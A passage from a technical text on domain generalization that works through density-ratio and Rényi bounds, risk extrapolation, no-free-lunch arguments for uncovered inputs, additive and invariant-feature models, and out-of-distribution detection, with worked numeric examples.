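In the running example, the target that always produces a lies outside the hull, like the one that always produces b. But a has probability 0.9 under D1, so C = 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The distribution-weighted rule with equal weights has a loss of 0.1 on both sources, so its loss on this target is at most about 0.11. Its actual loss is 0.1. Being in the hull is therefore not necessary for a guarantee, though it is sufficient.

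*Compositionality in Time Series* (2025) proves that the bound on the density ratio is also necessary. If the target risk is at most C times the source risk for every predictor in a class, then the ratio of target to source density is at most C everywhere. This result requires a class rich enough to contain predictors that fail only where the ratio is high.

### The Rényi bound

A single rare input can make the largest ratio enormous. Mansour and colleagues therefore use the Rényi divergence, which can average the ratios instead. Its exponential, which measured differences between labellings earlier, is here applied to inputs:

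d_α(D_T ‖ D_λ) = [ Σ_x D_T(x)^α / D_λ(x)^(α−1) ]^(1/(α−1)), for α > 1.

At α = 2, the exponentiated Rényi divergence from the target D_T to a mixture D_λ of the training domains, with weights λ, is the average of D_T(x)/D_λ(x) over the target's inputs. As α grows, high ratios count for more, and in the limit only the largest ratio matters. The target's divergence to the convex hull is the smallest such divergence over all λ. It equals 1 when the target is a mixture of the training domains and exceeds 1 otherwise.

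The proof splits each term of the target risk into two factors:

D_T(x) L(x) = [ D_T(x) / D_λ(x)^((α−1)/α) ] · [ D_λ(x)^((α−1)/α) L(x) ],

where L(x) is short for L(h(x), f(x)). Hölder's inequality bounds a sum of products Σ uv by (Σ u^p)^(1/p) (Σ v^q)^(1/q) whenever 1/p + 1/q = 1. With p = α and q = α/(α−1), it gives

R_T(h) ≤ d_α(D_T ‖ D_λ)^((α−1)/α) · [ Σ_x D_λ(x) L(x)^(α/(α−1)) ]^((α−1)/α).

If the loss never exceeds M, then L^(α/(α−1)) is at most L · M^(1/(α−1)), and so

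R_T(h) ≤ [ d_α(D_T ‖ D_λ) · R_λ(h) ]^((α−1)/α) · M^(1/α).

A learner who knows the target's input distribution can find the mixture nearest to it and use that mixture's weights in the distribution-weighted rule. The rule's loss on that mixture is at most ε, so ε replaces R_λ(h) in the bound. Finding the weights requires no information about the source predictors.

A learner who doesn't know the target can use the rule from the fixed-point theorem. The rule's loss is at most ε + δ on every mixture, including the one nearest to the target, so the only change to the bound is that ε becomes ε + δ. The same argument applies to a single predictor trained on all the data, with its worst-source risk in place of ε.

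For the target that always produces a, the nearest mixture is D1, and d_α is 1/0.9 for every α. With ε = 0.1 and M = 1, the bound is √0.111, or about 0.33, at α = 2 and approaches 0.11 as α goes to infinity. A learner who knew this target would put all the weight on D1 and use h1, which has zero loss on a.

Mansour and colleagues also bound the loss of two simpler rules. If D_T(x) ≤ ρ Σ_i D_i(x) for every x, the equal-weight rule has a loss of at most ρkε. If D_T(x) ≤ ρ max_i D_i(x) for every x, the same bound holds for the rule that uses the predictor whose source has the highest density at x. On the target that always produces a, the equal-weight rule has a bound of 0.20 and an actual loss of 0.1, while the highest-density rule has a bound of 0.22 and an actual loss of 0.

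Hoffman and colleagues extend the Rényi bound to cases where the labellings differ. Their regression result replaces ε with ε_T, the bound on the source predictors' losses after relabelling.

### Choosing α

The bound holds for every α above 1, so we can choose the α that makes it smallest. Suppose two sources have normally distributed inputs with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. A normal target with mean 1 and the same standard deviation lies halfway between them but is not a mixture of them, since no mixture of two different normal distributions is normal. Its density is at most √e (about 1.65) times that of the even mixture, so its risk is at most 1.65ε.

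*Moment Alignment* (2025) assumes that the target is a mixture of the sources and argues that this generally holds, giving Gaussian sources as a simple case. The example shows that the target may not be a mixture even when the sources are Gaussian. The Rényi bound still applies in that case, but with a factor above 1.

If the target's mean moves to 3, its density ratio to any mixture grows without limit as x increases, so the bound for α = ∞ is useless even though all three distributions have the same support. For finite α, d_α relative to the second source is e^(α/2). With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the bound is 0.165 at α = 2 and 0.126 at α = 3, but it exceeds 1 at α = 10. A small α limits the effect of a few extreme ratios, but it raises ε to a power well below 1. As α approaches 1, the bound approaches M and becomes uninformative.

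### When the shift falls on the errors

Mansour and colleagues also prove a nearly matching lower bound. They take identical sources and a classifier that is wrong only on a set of inputs whose total probability is ε. The target multiplies the probability of every input in that set by r and scales down the rest so that the total remains 1. The classifier's error on the target is then rε.

Suppose a classifier is right on every source review except the sarcastic ones, which make up 1% of source reviews. If half of travel reviews are sarcastic, and travel reviews otherwise resemble source reviews, the largest density ratio is 50 and the classifier's error on travel reviews is 50%. The upper bound is exactly 0.5 as α goes to infinity and 0.503 at α = 2. The construction requires r to be at most 1/ε, which is 100 here, but the theorem's statement omits this condition.

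The same ratios could also lower the classifier's error, to about 0.5%, if travel reviews instead contained 50 times as many reviews of some kind that it gets right. The divergence measures only how much the probabilities change, so the bound has to cover the worst case, in which the reviews that the classifier gets wrong become more common.

Colored MNIST follows this construction exactly if each image and its label count as one input. A predictor that uses only colour is wrong on 20% of images in the first source and 90% in the test domain. Mismatched pairs of colour and label are 4.5 times as probable in the test domain as in the first source, so the bound is 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9, which equals the test error. The bound is tight only because the benchmark's designers chose the shift to defeat predictors that rely on colour.

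### Experiments and estimated densities

Mansour and colleagues tested a target outside the hull in an experiment with four clusters. Each source contained three of the clusters, and the target contained all four. They centred the clusters on the corners of a square and gave opposite corners the same label. Each source predictor was linear and misclassified every target point in at least one quadrant. The distribution-weighted rule could avoid this by choosing the appropriate predictor for each quadrant.

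An even mixture of the two sources gives each shared cluster a third of the probability and each of the others a sixth, while the target gives every cluster a quarter. The density ratio is therefore at most 1.5, so the bound multiplies ε by at most 1.5. Mansour and colleagues varied the rule's weights from one source to the other and found that the squared error, averaged over 100 generated datasets, had a curve of the same shape as the Rényi divergence.

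In their review experiment, which had the same proportions, the combined rule again improved significantly on both source predictors. In a harder test, they trained each predictor on 1,000 reviews from one category and tested on an even mixture of two others. For example, they trained one predictor on DVD reviews and another on book reviews, then tested on reviews of kitchen goods and electronics. The combined rule could still do significantly better than either predictor, even though the categories' proportions no longer bound the density ratio.

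Using estimated source densities weakens the guarantee further. If the estimates are within a factor of 1.2 of the true densities in both directions, the bound grows by a factor of 1.44 in the limit as α goes to infinity, as it does for mixtures. For the four-cluster target, it rises from 1.5ε to 2.16ε. For finite α, the proof applies Hölder's inequality twice, which at α = 2 turns an ε of 0.01 into 0.01^(1/4), or about 0.32, even if the estimates are perfect and the target is a mixture.

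With unlabelled target inputs, an engineer can estimate the target risk itself instead of only bounding it. Each labelled source example is weighted by the density ratio w(x) = D_T(x)/D_λ(x), because the average of w(x)L(x) over D_λ is exactly R_T(h). *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) shows that an error in the ratio shifts this average by at most the largest loss times the average absolute error in w. For example, if losses are at most 1 and the average absolute error in w is 0.1, the risk estimate shifts by at most 0.1.

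Sampling error is often the larger problem. With m labelled examples, the variance of the weighted average can be as large as M²d_2/m. In the sarcasm example d_2 is about 25, so 2,000 source reviews may give an estimate only as precise as one from about 80 travel reviews. *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios* (2025) cites evidence that such corrections can be fragile and have high variance even for seemingly minor shifts.

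### Negative weights

As the running example showed, the mixture identity also holds for affine combinations of the sources, whose weights w_i sum to one but may be negative. The target that always produces a is 1.125 D1 − 0.125 D2. A larger weight on D1 makes the probability of b negative. For example, weights of 1.5 and −0.5 give 1.3 to a and −0.3 to b. No choice of weights gives c a nonzero probability.

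A predictor with the same risk on every source therefore has that risk on every target that is an affine combination of the sources. This is why the equal-weight rule's loss on the target that always produces *a* is exactly 0.1, slightly below the Rényi bound of 0.11.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* turns this property into a training objective. It allows weights as low as some negative number λ_min and minimises the largest resulting combination of risks:

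max over w of Σ_i w_i R_i(h) = (1 − kλ_min) max_i R_i(h) + λ_min Σ_i R_i(h).

At the maximum, every source except the worst has weight λ_min, and the worst source has the remaining weight. Setting λ_min to 0 gives the usual worst-source objective. As λ_min becomes more negative, the objective penalises differences between the source risks more heavily, and in the limit the risks must be equal. A variant that proved more stable in practice minimises the sum of the source risks, Σ_i R_i(h), plus β times their variance.

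This approach helps on Colored MNIST, where the test domain is exactly 8 times the first source minus 7 times the second, because 8 × 0.8 − 7 × 0.9 = 0.1. A colour-only predictor has risks of 0.2 and 0.1 on the sources, while the best shape-only predictor has a risk of 0.25 on every domain. Between these two, worst-source training selects the colour predictor, but risk extrapolation selects the shape predictor once λ_min is below −0.5.

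In the experiments, the variance version of risk extrapolation was 68.7% accurate on the test domain, compared with 22.3% for worst-source training and 17.1% for pooled training. Some of these results relied on tuning on the test domain. In the DomainBed benchmark suite, with tuning only on source data, the accuracies of risk extrapolation and pooled training were within one percentage point of each other on all four datasets, including Colored MNIST.

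Equalising risks can also help under shared labelling if the model is too simple. Suppose input a has label 1, input b has label 0, and the model can only output a constant. One source produces a with probability 0.6 and the other with probability 0.8, and both otherwise produce b. Pooled and worst-source training both produce a model that always predicts 1, which has risks of 0.4 and 0.2 on the sources but a risk of 1 on a target that always produces b. Always predicting ½ has a risk of ½ on all three domains, which is higher on the sources but half as high on this target.

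The method works badly when one source has noisier labels. Label noise and a poor fit both raise the source's risk, so the method may make predictions worse on the clean source without improving them on the noisy one. Large weights also amplify errors in the estimated risks. With weights of 8 and −7, an error of 0.01 in each source risk can shift the calculated target risk by up to 0.15.

*Accounting for Unobserved Confounding in Domain Generalization* (Bellot and van der Schaar, 2022) considers unobserved variables that affect both the inputs and the label. These variables can make even the correct causal model's risk differ between sources, so equal risks are the wrong goal. In a simulation where the true coefficients were 0 and 1, risk extrapolation estimated 0.14 and 0.62. The paper's method, which equalises the gradients of the loss instead, estimated 0.01 and 0.95.

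Bellot and van der Schaar also bound the worst risk over affine combinations by the average source risk plus penalties for differences between the sources in gradients and in the average squared label. These penalties grow as larger negative weights are allowed. In a test on chest X-rays, 90% and 80% of the pneumonia cases in the two training sets came from one collection of images, compared with 10% in the test set. Their method was 63.1% accurate, risk extrapolation was 57.7% accurate, and pooled training was 52.7% accurate, barely better than guessing. They stress that the shift must be in the same direction as the differences between the training domains.

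Even then, a natural shift need not be an affine combination. For the two normal sources with means 0 and 2, weights of −0.5 and 1.5 give the desired mean of 3 but a negative density at every input below about 0.45. The normal distribution with mean 3 is not an affine combination of the sources, but the Rényi bound covers it. The bound also covers the four-cluster target, which is not an affine combination of its sources because every such combination gives the shared clusters two-thirds of the probability.

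*Compositional Risk Minimization* (2024) avoids negative probabilities by combining log-densities. Suppose each domain has two attributes, such as product and language, and the log-density of a review is a sum of one term for each. Adding the log-densities for German books and English DVDs, subtracting the one for English books, and rescaling then gives the distribution of German DVD reviews. The paper also proves that when the new pair of attributes is not an affine combination of the observed pairs, a model can match every training distribution exactly and still be wrong about the new one.

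### Interpolation and extrapolation as a game

In *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski examine the common belief that ordinary training can interpolate between domains but cannot extrapolate beyond them. They define interpolation as the case where the test domain can be any mixture of the source domains, and extrapolation as the case where it can be any affine combination of them whose weights are all above some negative limit.

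If the learner picks a predictor once and an adversary then picks the weights, the two tasks look much alike, because in both the adversary's best choice is one of k extreme weightings. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore repeat the game for T rounds. In each round the learner picks a predictor, the adversary picks weights, and the learner's loss is the resulting combination of source risks. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the best single predictor in hindsight.

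| Adversary's weights | When the adversary chooses | Lowest achievable regret |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative | After seeing each predictor | Order log T, by ordinary risk minimisation |
| Possibly negative | After seeing each predictor | Proportional to T, so the average never reaches zero |
| Possibly negative | Before the game starts | Order √T, by risk minimisation with added noise |

Ordinary risk minimisation here means choosing the predictor with the lowest total loss over all rounds so far. In the last case, this requires a subroutine that can minimise non-convex functions. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that guaranteeing regret that grows more slowly than T is NP-hard in this case, by showing that an algorithm that did so could approximate a hard graph problem. This computational gap between interpolation and extrapolation is much larger than the statistical gap, which is between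 log T and √T.

These hardness results depend on negative probabilities. The game assumes that the loss on each example is a strongly convex function of the model's parameters. The risk on any real distribution is an average of such losses, so it is strongly convex too, and ordinary risk minimisation has regret of order log T. In the hardness proof that covers every algorithm, the adversary's combination gives some parameters a negative average squared error, which no dataset could produce. Rosenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that their combinations need not be distributions and treat them as reweighted risks. But if the adversary were limited to real distributions outside the hull, such as the target that always produces a, the gap would disappear.

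Ordinary risk minimisation is also optimal only in how fast its regret grows against the worst sequence of domains, ignoring constant factors. After each test, the learner can train on that domain before meeting the next one, so low regret does not imply low risk on the first encounter with a new domain. Regret is measured against the best single predictor, which may itself be poor. If one predictor is best on every source, the lower bound for interpolation is zero, since ordinary risk minimisation finds that predictor after one round.

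In this game, the regret of ordinary training grows at the best possible rate for both interpolation and extrapolation, provided that training adds noise when extrapolating and the adversary commits in advance. The game therefore doesn't support the belief that ordinary training interpolates well but extrapolates badly. Since ordinary training does fail in practice, Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that reweighting the training domains may be a poor model of how new domains differ.

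Part of the disagreement comes from different uses of the word "interpolation". *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* (2026) uses it for predictions in regions where training data are dense, and "extrapolation" for predictions far from the data. In that sense, the target that always produces *a* requires only interpolation, although it lies outside the hull. The test domain of Colored MNIST also requires only interpolation, because both sources contain the same digits in both colours. Pooled training fails there because the relationship between colour and label has reversed.

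## Inputs that no training domain covers

The Rényi bound is infinite for any target that can produce the input c from the running example, because neither source produces it. A better proof would not fix this, because without prior information about the label of c, no learner can guarantee a prediction on c that is better than a guess, even with unlimited data from the sources.

### Two labellings and one dataset

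The argument has four premises:

1. The training data contain labels only for inputs that some source produces.
2. Two labellings, f and f′, agree on all those inputs and give opposite labels (0 and 1) to every other input. Nothing known in advance rules out either one.
3. The learner chooses its predictor using only these data, and perhaps some random numbers.
4. The target gives a total probability of m to inputs outside the training support.

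The training data are the same under f and f′, so the learner returns the same predictor h. Suppose h outputs v on some uncovered input. Its absolute loss there is v under one labelling and 1 − v under the other, which adds up to 1. Summed over all uncovered inputs, the two target risks therefore add up to at least m, so at least one of them is m/2 or more.

The target (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) has m = 0.2. If a predictor is right on a and b and outputs 1 on c, its risk is 0 when f(c) = 1 and 0.2 when f(c) = 0, for an average of 0.1. If it outputs ½ on c, its risk is 0.1 in both cases. No output guarantees a risk below 0.1.

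Averaging over all labellings of the uncovered inputs gives the same m/2, since each labelling pairs up with its opposite. Under the squared loss, the limit is m/4, because an output of ½ has a loss of only ¼. If the labels are star ratings from one to five and the loss is the error rate, any guess is wrong under four-fifths of the labellings, so the average is 0.8m.

Unlabelled inputs from the target show that c makes up 20% of the target, but not how to label it. For the same reason, if an algorithm aligns the two separate intervals in the example from Zhao and colleagues, unlabelled inputs aren't enough to determine whether it has matched the labels or reversed them.

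The harm also has an upper limit. In *Hierarchical Domain Generalization*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that if a learner fits every label in the observed region, its error is at most the probability that a target input falls outside that region, which is 0.2 in the example. If 1% of travel reviews were unlike anything in the training domains, they could add at most one percentage point to the error rate.

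### What remains of the earlier bounds

Bounds that rely on mixtures or density ratios provide no guarantee for this target, because every weighting of the sources gives c zero probability. The smoothed distribution-weighted rule outputs ½ on c, which happens to be the safest answer, but it would output 1 if both source predictors output 1 on c.

The bound based on γ still holds. The even mixture of the training domains is one of the nearest to the target, and γ is 0.4 if the class of classifiers can separate c from a and b. The bound is then the risk on that mixture plus γ/2 = 0.2, which is exactly the most that errors on c can add to the risk. For a target that produces only c, γ/2 is 1 and the bound is vacuous. *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains* (Dong and Ma, 2022) notes that such distances are probably large whenever the supports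 don't overlap and the class contains two-layer neural networks, because some function in the class can then distinguish the domains.

The Wasserstein bound of Yeom and colleagues also stays finite, because it depends on how far probability must move to reach c. But if the distance compares labelled examples, it depends on c's unknown label. If it compares only inputs, the bound requires the loss to change slowly between c and its neighbours. That restricts the possible labels, so the second premise no longer holds.

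### What does not follow

The argument proves that no guarantee below m/2 exists. It does not show that the error on uncovered inputs will be high or establish how learners compare on those inputs, although people sometimes draw both conclusions from it.

The error may well be low. If those customers are happy, h1 is right about all of them. The argument shows only that we can't know this from the source data.

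Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, explain the classic results with bowls of oatmeal. Each bowl has three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds. A learner has tasted six kinds and must predict whether the other two are tasty. Those two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both kinds right under one labelling, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Every learner's error, averaged over the four labellings, is therefore ½. David Wolpert, who proved early versions of these theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

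Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this conclusion depends on giving every labelling the same probability, which nothing in the problem justifies. Under that distribution, the labels of the six tasted kinds carry no information about the other two, so using it amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Under other distributions, some learners do better than others. The theorem doesn't show which learners these are, and source data can't either if the learners agree on every input the sources produce.

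Methods can perform very differently on particular problems. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) tested two methods at increasing distances from the training tasks. With distance, errors rose sharply for the standard method and more slowly for one that built up to distant tasks in several small steps. That result depends on how the tasks relate to one another, which the two-labellings argument leaves out.

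Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose judging a learning algorithm relative to a model, which is a set of hypotheses that the user supplies along with the data. The algorithm should do as well as possible if the model is right. For inputs that no training domain covers, this means asking which labellings are really possible instead of assuming that all of them are.

### Restricting the possible labellings

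Hardly anyone believes that the labels of new inputs could be anything. *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* gives the example of photographs of dogs from unseen camera angles, which still show dogs.

A small hypothesis class can turn such a belief into a guarantee. Suppose that every labelling in H gives c the same label as a, perhaps because c is the same kind of review written in another language. Since a has label 1 in the sources, c must also have label 1. No classifier built from H can separate c from a, so the target (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) is indistinguishable from (0.6, 0.4, 0), which lies in the hull, and the γ term in the bound is therefore zero. This guarantee depends on the true labelling being in H, and we can't test that with source data, because c never appears in it.

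Dong and Ma ask when any two functions in a class F that agree on a source P must also agree on a target Q. They measure this with the ratio

τ = sup over f, g in F of E_Q[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E_P[(f(x) − g(x))²].

If g is the true labelling, the squared error on the target is at most τ times the squared error on the source. When F contains all bounded functions, τ is the largest ratio of target density to source density, which is infinite if the target puts probability on inputs outside the source's support. With a smaller class F, τ can be finite even then.

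In the simplest case, the class contains the linear functions f(x) = vx of a single number x, and the source inputs have an average square of 1. If the target always produces x = 10, then τ = 100, even if the source never produces inputs near 10. A source error of 0.0001 then guarantees a target error of at most 0.01. With several features, the guarantee requires the source inputs to vary in every direction in which the target inputs do.

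Neural networks are too flexible for agreement on the source to guarantee agreement on the target. Dong and Ma report that, under a mild technical condition, if the target's support extends beyond the source's, some pair of two-layer networks agrees perfectly on the source but differs greatly on the target. In one dimension, a single unit is enough. For example, the functions 0 and max(0, x − 1) are identical for every x up to 1 but differ by 9 at x = 10.

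A trained network still has to output something at 10. According to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, networks built from such units quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin. With sufficiently diverse training data, they can therefore extrapolate a linear function, but they don't extrapolate most nonlinear ones. Training data can reveal curvature only inside their support, so a function that is straight there may still curve outside it.

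### Additive models

Dong and Ma's own theorems cover functions of the form f(x) = f1(x1) + f2(x2), where f1 and f2 can be any functions at all. Suppose the average rating of a review is the sum of a term for its language and a term for the product category:

| Average rating | Books | DVDs |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| German | 3.8 | never observed |

German reviews are 0.2 stars lower for books, so they must also be 0.2 stars lower for DVDs. The training data therefore determine the rating for German DVDs, 3.8 + 3.5 − 4.0 = 3.3 stars, even though they contain no German DVD reviews.

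The data determine the function only if the observed combinations connect all the languages and categories in a single network, where each observed pair is a link. It isn't enough for each language and each category to appear somewhere. If the sources contain only English books and German DVDs, adding one star to the term for English and subtracting one from the term for books changes no prediction on the sources, but it raises the prediction for English DVDs by one star and lowers the prediction for German books by one.

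For two discrete features, the theorem states

τ ≤ (2/λ₂) · max Q(x_i = t) / P(x_i = t).

The maximum is over the values t of each single feature, so it can be finite even when the density ratio of whole inputs is infinite. The eigenvalue λ₂ measures how well connected the network is, and it is zero if the network splits into separate parts. In the table, with equal numbers of reviews in the three observed cells, λ₂ is ½. If the target contains only German DVD reviews, the largest single-feature ratio is 3, so the bound on τ is 12, while its true value is 9. A model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 stars on the sources therefore has one of at most 0.3 stars on German DVD reviews.

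This assumes that ratings really are additive, and three cells can't test that, because an additive model fits any three numbers exactly. With three languages, three categories and eight observed cells, the model has five free parameters, so the data could refute it. They still couldn't confirm it for the ninth cell. Dong and Ma also bound the error when additivity holds only approximately. If the best additive model has a mean squared error of ε_F on an even mixture of source and target, the target error is at most

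(8τ + 4) ε_F + 4τ · (source error).

With τ = 9, the factor on ε_F is 76. Half of the data that define ε_F come from the target, so it can't be measured from the sources alone.

For continuous features, Dong and Ma assume that every pair of features has a joint normal distribution and that each feature has the same distribution in source and target. Then τ is at most d/λ_min, where d is the number of features and λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of their correlation matrix. Their example model predicts lightning storms from rainfall and temperature, and is trained on the west coast of the United States and used on the east coast. Each feature has a similar range on both coasts, but the west coast's rainy season is in winter. With two features and a source correlation of 0.9, τ is at most 20. Two normal features that aren't perfectly correlated have positive density at every combination of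 values, so no input is strictly uncovered. The theorem is still useful because the density ratio can be unbounded. An engineer can check the source correlations and, once unlabelled target data arrive, compare the single-feature distributions.

Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogenous Distribution Shift*, allow the distributions of single features to change too. They assume that the answer is the sum of a function of a simple feature and a function of a complex one, and bound the target error by

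2 (ν_joint · error in the simple part + ν_complex · total error),

where the errors are measured on the source, ν_joint is the largest density ratio for the two features together and ν_complex is the ratio for the complex feature alone. Suppose these ratios are 100 and 2, the total error is 0.01 and the error in the simple part is 0.0001. The bound is then 0.06, compared with 1 for the ordinary density-ratio bound. If the simple part is linear, a ratio of covariances can replace ν_joint. This ratio can be finite even when the target produces values of the simple feature that the source never does. In experiments on vision and imitation tasks, Simchowitz and colleagues found that deep networks, which aren't additive, were also more resilient to shifts in simpler features.

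Additivity can be relaxed if the sources contain more combinations of attributes. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) considers domains described by m attributes that are each present or absent, where the log-density is a sum of terms for small groups of attributes. Ten attributes give 1,024 combinations, 56 of which have at most two attributes present. If there are no interactions among three or more attributes, two models of this form that are equivalent on those 56 are equivalent on all 1,024. A three-way interaction can't be detected from those 56 domains, but it could be from a single domain with three attributes present.

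Noise can also provide information about unseen inputs if it is added to the input rather than to the outcome. Suppose an outcome is g(x + noise), where g is increasing and the noise has a known distribution between −0.2 and 0.2. Even if the training inputs stop at x = 1, the outcomes recorded there reveal g for inputs up to 1.2. *Engression* (2023) proves that if the outcome is g(x) + noise, two increasing functions can agree on the training support and differ by any amount outside it. Training data can often distinguish the two cases, because noise inside g makes the outcomes more spread out where g is steep. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) also builds on noise inside g.

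### Invariant features

Another approach assumes that some features have the same relationship to the label in every domain, including unseen ones, while the relationship varies for other features. Invariant risk minimization looks for features on which one classifier is optimal in all the training domains. Ideally, only the stable features meet this condition.

*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyses when invariant risk minimization works. In its model, the label is 1 or −1. The invariant features are normally distributed around a mean that depends only on the label, while the means of the d_e environmental features also depend on the domain. The learner observes a function of all these features and has unlimited data from E training domains. The method requires a single classifier, applied to the learned features, to be optimal in every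 training domain. If the observed function is linear and E > d_e, then, apart from degenerate cases, every linear solution that meets this requirement uses only invariant features. Its classifier is optimal for those features in every possible domain. If E ≤ d_e and the environmental means are linearly independent, some solution that meets the requirement uses environmental features and has a lower training risk than the invariant predictor.

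A combination of environmental features can look invariant across the training domains and still fail in a new one. Suppose there are two training domains and two environmental features, all with variance 1. For examples with label 1, the features have means of 2 and 1 in one domain and 1 and 2 in the other, with the signs reversed for label −1. The sum of the two features then has a mean of 3 in both domains, so it looks invariant, and its sign predicts the label with 98.3% accuracy. An invariant feature with a mean of 1 and the same variance would give 84.1%. In a new domain with means of −1 and −2, the accuracy of the sum falls to 1.7%. A third training domain with means of 3 and −1 would have shown that the sum is not invariant, because its mean there is 2.

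Each additional domain rules out one more combination of this kind. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data such as images to have far more environmental features than training domains. These features are hidden inside the observed data, so an engineer can't easily count them to check whether E is large enough.

If the observed data are a nonlinear function of the features, even many training domains may not be enough. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that uses only invariant features inside large balls around the training domains' means, and behaves like a predictor trained on the pooled data everywhere else. For one choice of radius, the fraction of training data outside the balls is at most exp(−d_e/32), where d_e is the number of environmental features. With 1,000 such features this is about 3 in 100 trillion, so no realistic dataset would distinguish this predictor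 from the truly invariant one. In a domain far enough from all the training means, nearly every input falls outside the balls. If the environmental features there are also correlated strongly enough with the opposite label, the error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

This is the two-labellings argument applied to predictors. The normal distributions in this model cover every input, but the training data almost never include the regions where the two predictors differ. The construction proves that the training objective can't exclude the bad predictor, but it doesn't prove that training will find it. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* reports that the method's practical, linear form can miss natural invariances even in very simple problems, and can then do worse than ordinary training.

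### Why a small hypothesis class is not enough

These results restrict the possible labellings, but each also depends on having the right training domains. With the same hypothesis class, the additive model works if the observed combinations are connected and fails otherwise. Yang and colleagues prove that this dependence is unavoidable.

The setting is an infinite list of possible inputs, each labelled 0 or 1 without noise. A hierarchy determines the order in which the learner receives the labels, one finite region at a time. The no-free-lunch theorem for this setting applies to any class H with at least three labellings. For every number M, there is a hierarchy under which no learner can identify every labelling in H within the first M levels.

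The proof takes any three labellings from H. On each input, at least two of them agree, because there are only two labels. Since there are infinitely many inputs, some pair agrees on infinitely many of them. A hierarchy that starts with those inputs can keep the pair indistinguishable for arbitrarily long. For example, suppose the inputs are whole numbers and H contains three rules: always 0, 1 only on even numbers, and 1 only on multiples of 3. The first two rules agree on every odd number, so even a million odd numbers can't distinguish them, although the number 2 would.

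A guarantee therefore depends on both the class and the hierarchy, and useful guarantees are possible once the hierarchy is fixed. Yang and colleagues cite a result for finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time. If the true rule needs at most q states, the labels of all strings of up to 2q − 2 symbols determine the labels of all longer strings. With ten states, strings of up to 18 symbols are enough. The result doesn't cover training on easy problems and testing on hard ones, because ordering strings by difficulty is different from ordering them by length.

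Accepting a small error doesn't remove the problem. If H is finite and the training distribution gives every input positive probability, then for any given target distribution, a large enough sample makes the error small whichever labelling in H is true. But for any H with at least three labellings, and any target distribution that covers all inputs, Yang and colleagues construct a training distribution that covers infinitely many inputs and still doesn't let any learner guarantee a small error. For every learner and sample size, the error exceeds a fixed positive amount with probability at least ½ under some labelling in H. The training distribution has to cover inputs on which the candidate labellings differ, however many other inputs it covers.

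### Detecting uncovered inputs and abstaining

An engineer might have the system refuse to answer on uncovered inputs. In the running example, the system can easily do this by answering on a and b, which it has observed, and passing c to a person. With m = 0.2, a detector that catches 95% of uncovered inputs would limit their contribution to the error to 0.01.

With richer inputs, almost every new input differs from all the training examples, and the detector has to determine which differences matter. Fang (2024) proved in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* that this cannot be learned in several settings, and gave conditions under which it can. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) worked out more of these conditions in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. In their setting, the learner receives samples only from the training distribution. At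 test time, a fraction α of inputs comes from an unknown new distribution, and the detector must identify them.

| What the designer knows | Can a detector succeed with enough data? | Is there a sample size that works for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| The two supports are disjoint | No | No |
| The supports are more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only if the training support has a known maximum width |
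| The supports are disjoint and one of the densities has a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Only if the training support has a known maximum width |
| The supports are disjoint and the training support is convex | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
| As above, and the training distribution has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions |

Disjoint supports guarantee that a perfect detector exists but, surprisingly, not that it can be learned. In one of Garov and Chaudhuri's examples, ordinary inputs can fall anywhere between 0 and 1 except at a single point, where all the new inputs fall. A finite sample can't show which of the many unobserved points is the special one. A detector that rejects unobserved points rejects nearly all ordinary inputs, and one that accepts them also accepts the new inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that no learning rule has an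 expected error below α(1 − α) in every case with disjoint supports. For α = 0.2 this bound is 0.16, while a system that never abstains has an error of 0.2.

If the supports of ordinary and new inputs are known to be a distance τ apart, one can accept any input within τ of a training example without accepting a new one. As the data grow, the balls of radius τ around the examples cover more of the training distribution, but in high dimensions this can take very many examples. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional ball ten times as wide as each of these balls, covering it takes at least ten billion examples.

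The rule for convex supports accepts every input inside the convex hull of the training examples and rejects all others. It works in the limit of infinite data if the training distribution has a density. In practice, it could reject almost every input, including all the CIFAR-10 test images.

Training data can't be used to verify the distance τ either, because τ depends on inputs that nobody has collected. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well on standard benchmarks because the new images there happen to have favourable properties, such as being well separated from the training images. A detector's 95% success rate on one kind of new input doesn't imply the same rate on another kind without a further assumption.

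A perfect detector of uncovered inputs would still miss some failures. It would never abstain on the test domain of Colored MNIST, where every input resembles the training inputs. It also can't detect anything that the system's representation has removed, such as the travel-specific words that the shop's encoding drops.

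## How many randomly drawn domains are enough

The guarantees so far apply to any target with a known relation to the sources, such as lying in their hull. Another kind of guarantee assumes that the training domains and the new domain are independent draws from one distribution over domains, the meta-distribution. A predictor that does well on many training domains will then probably do well on most new ones, including those outside the hull.

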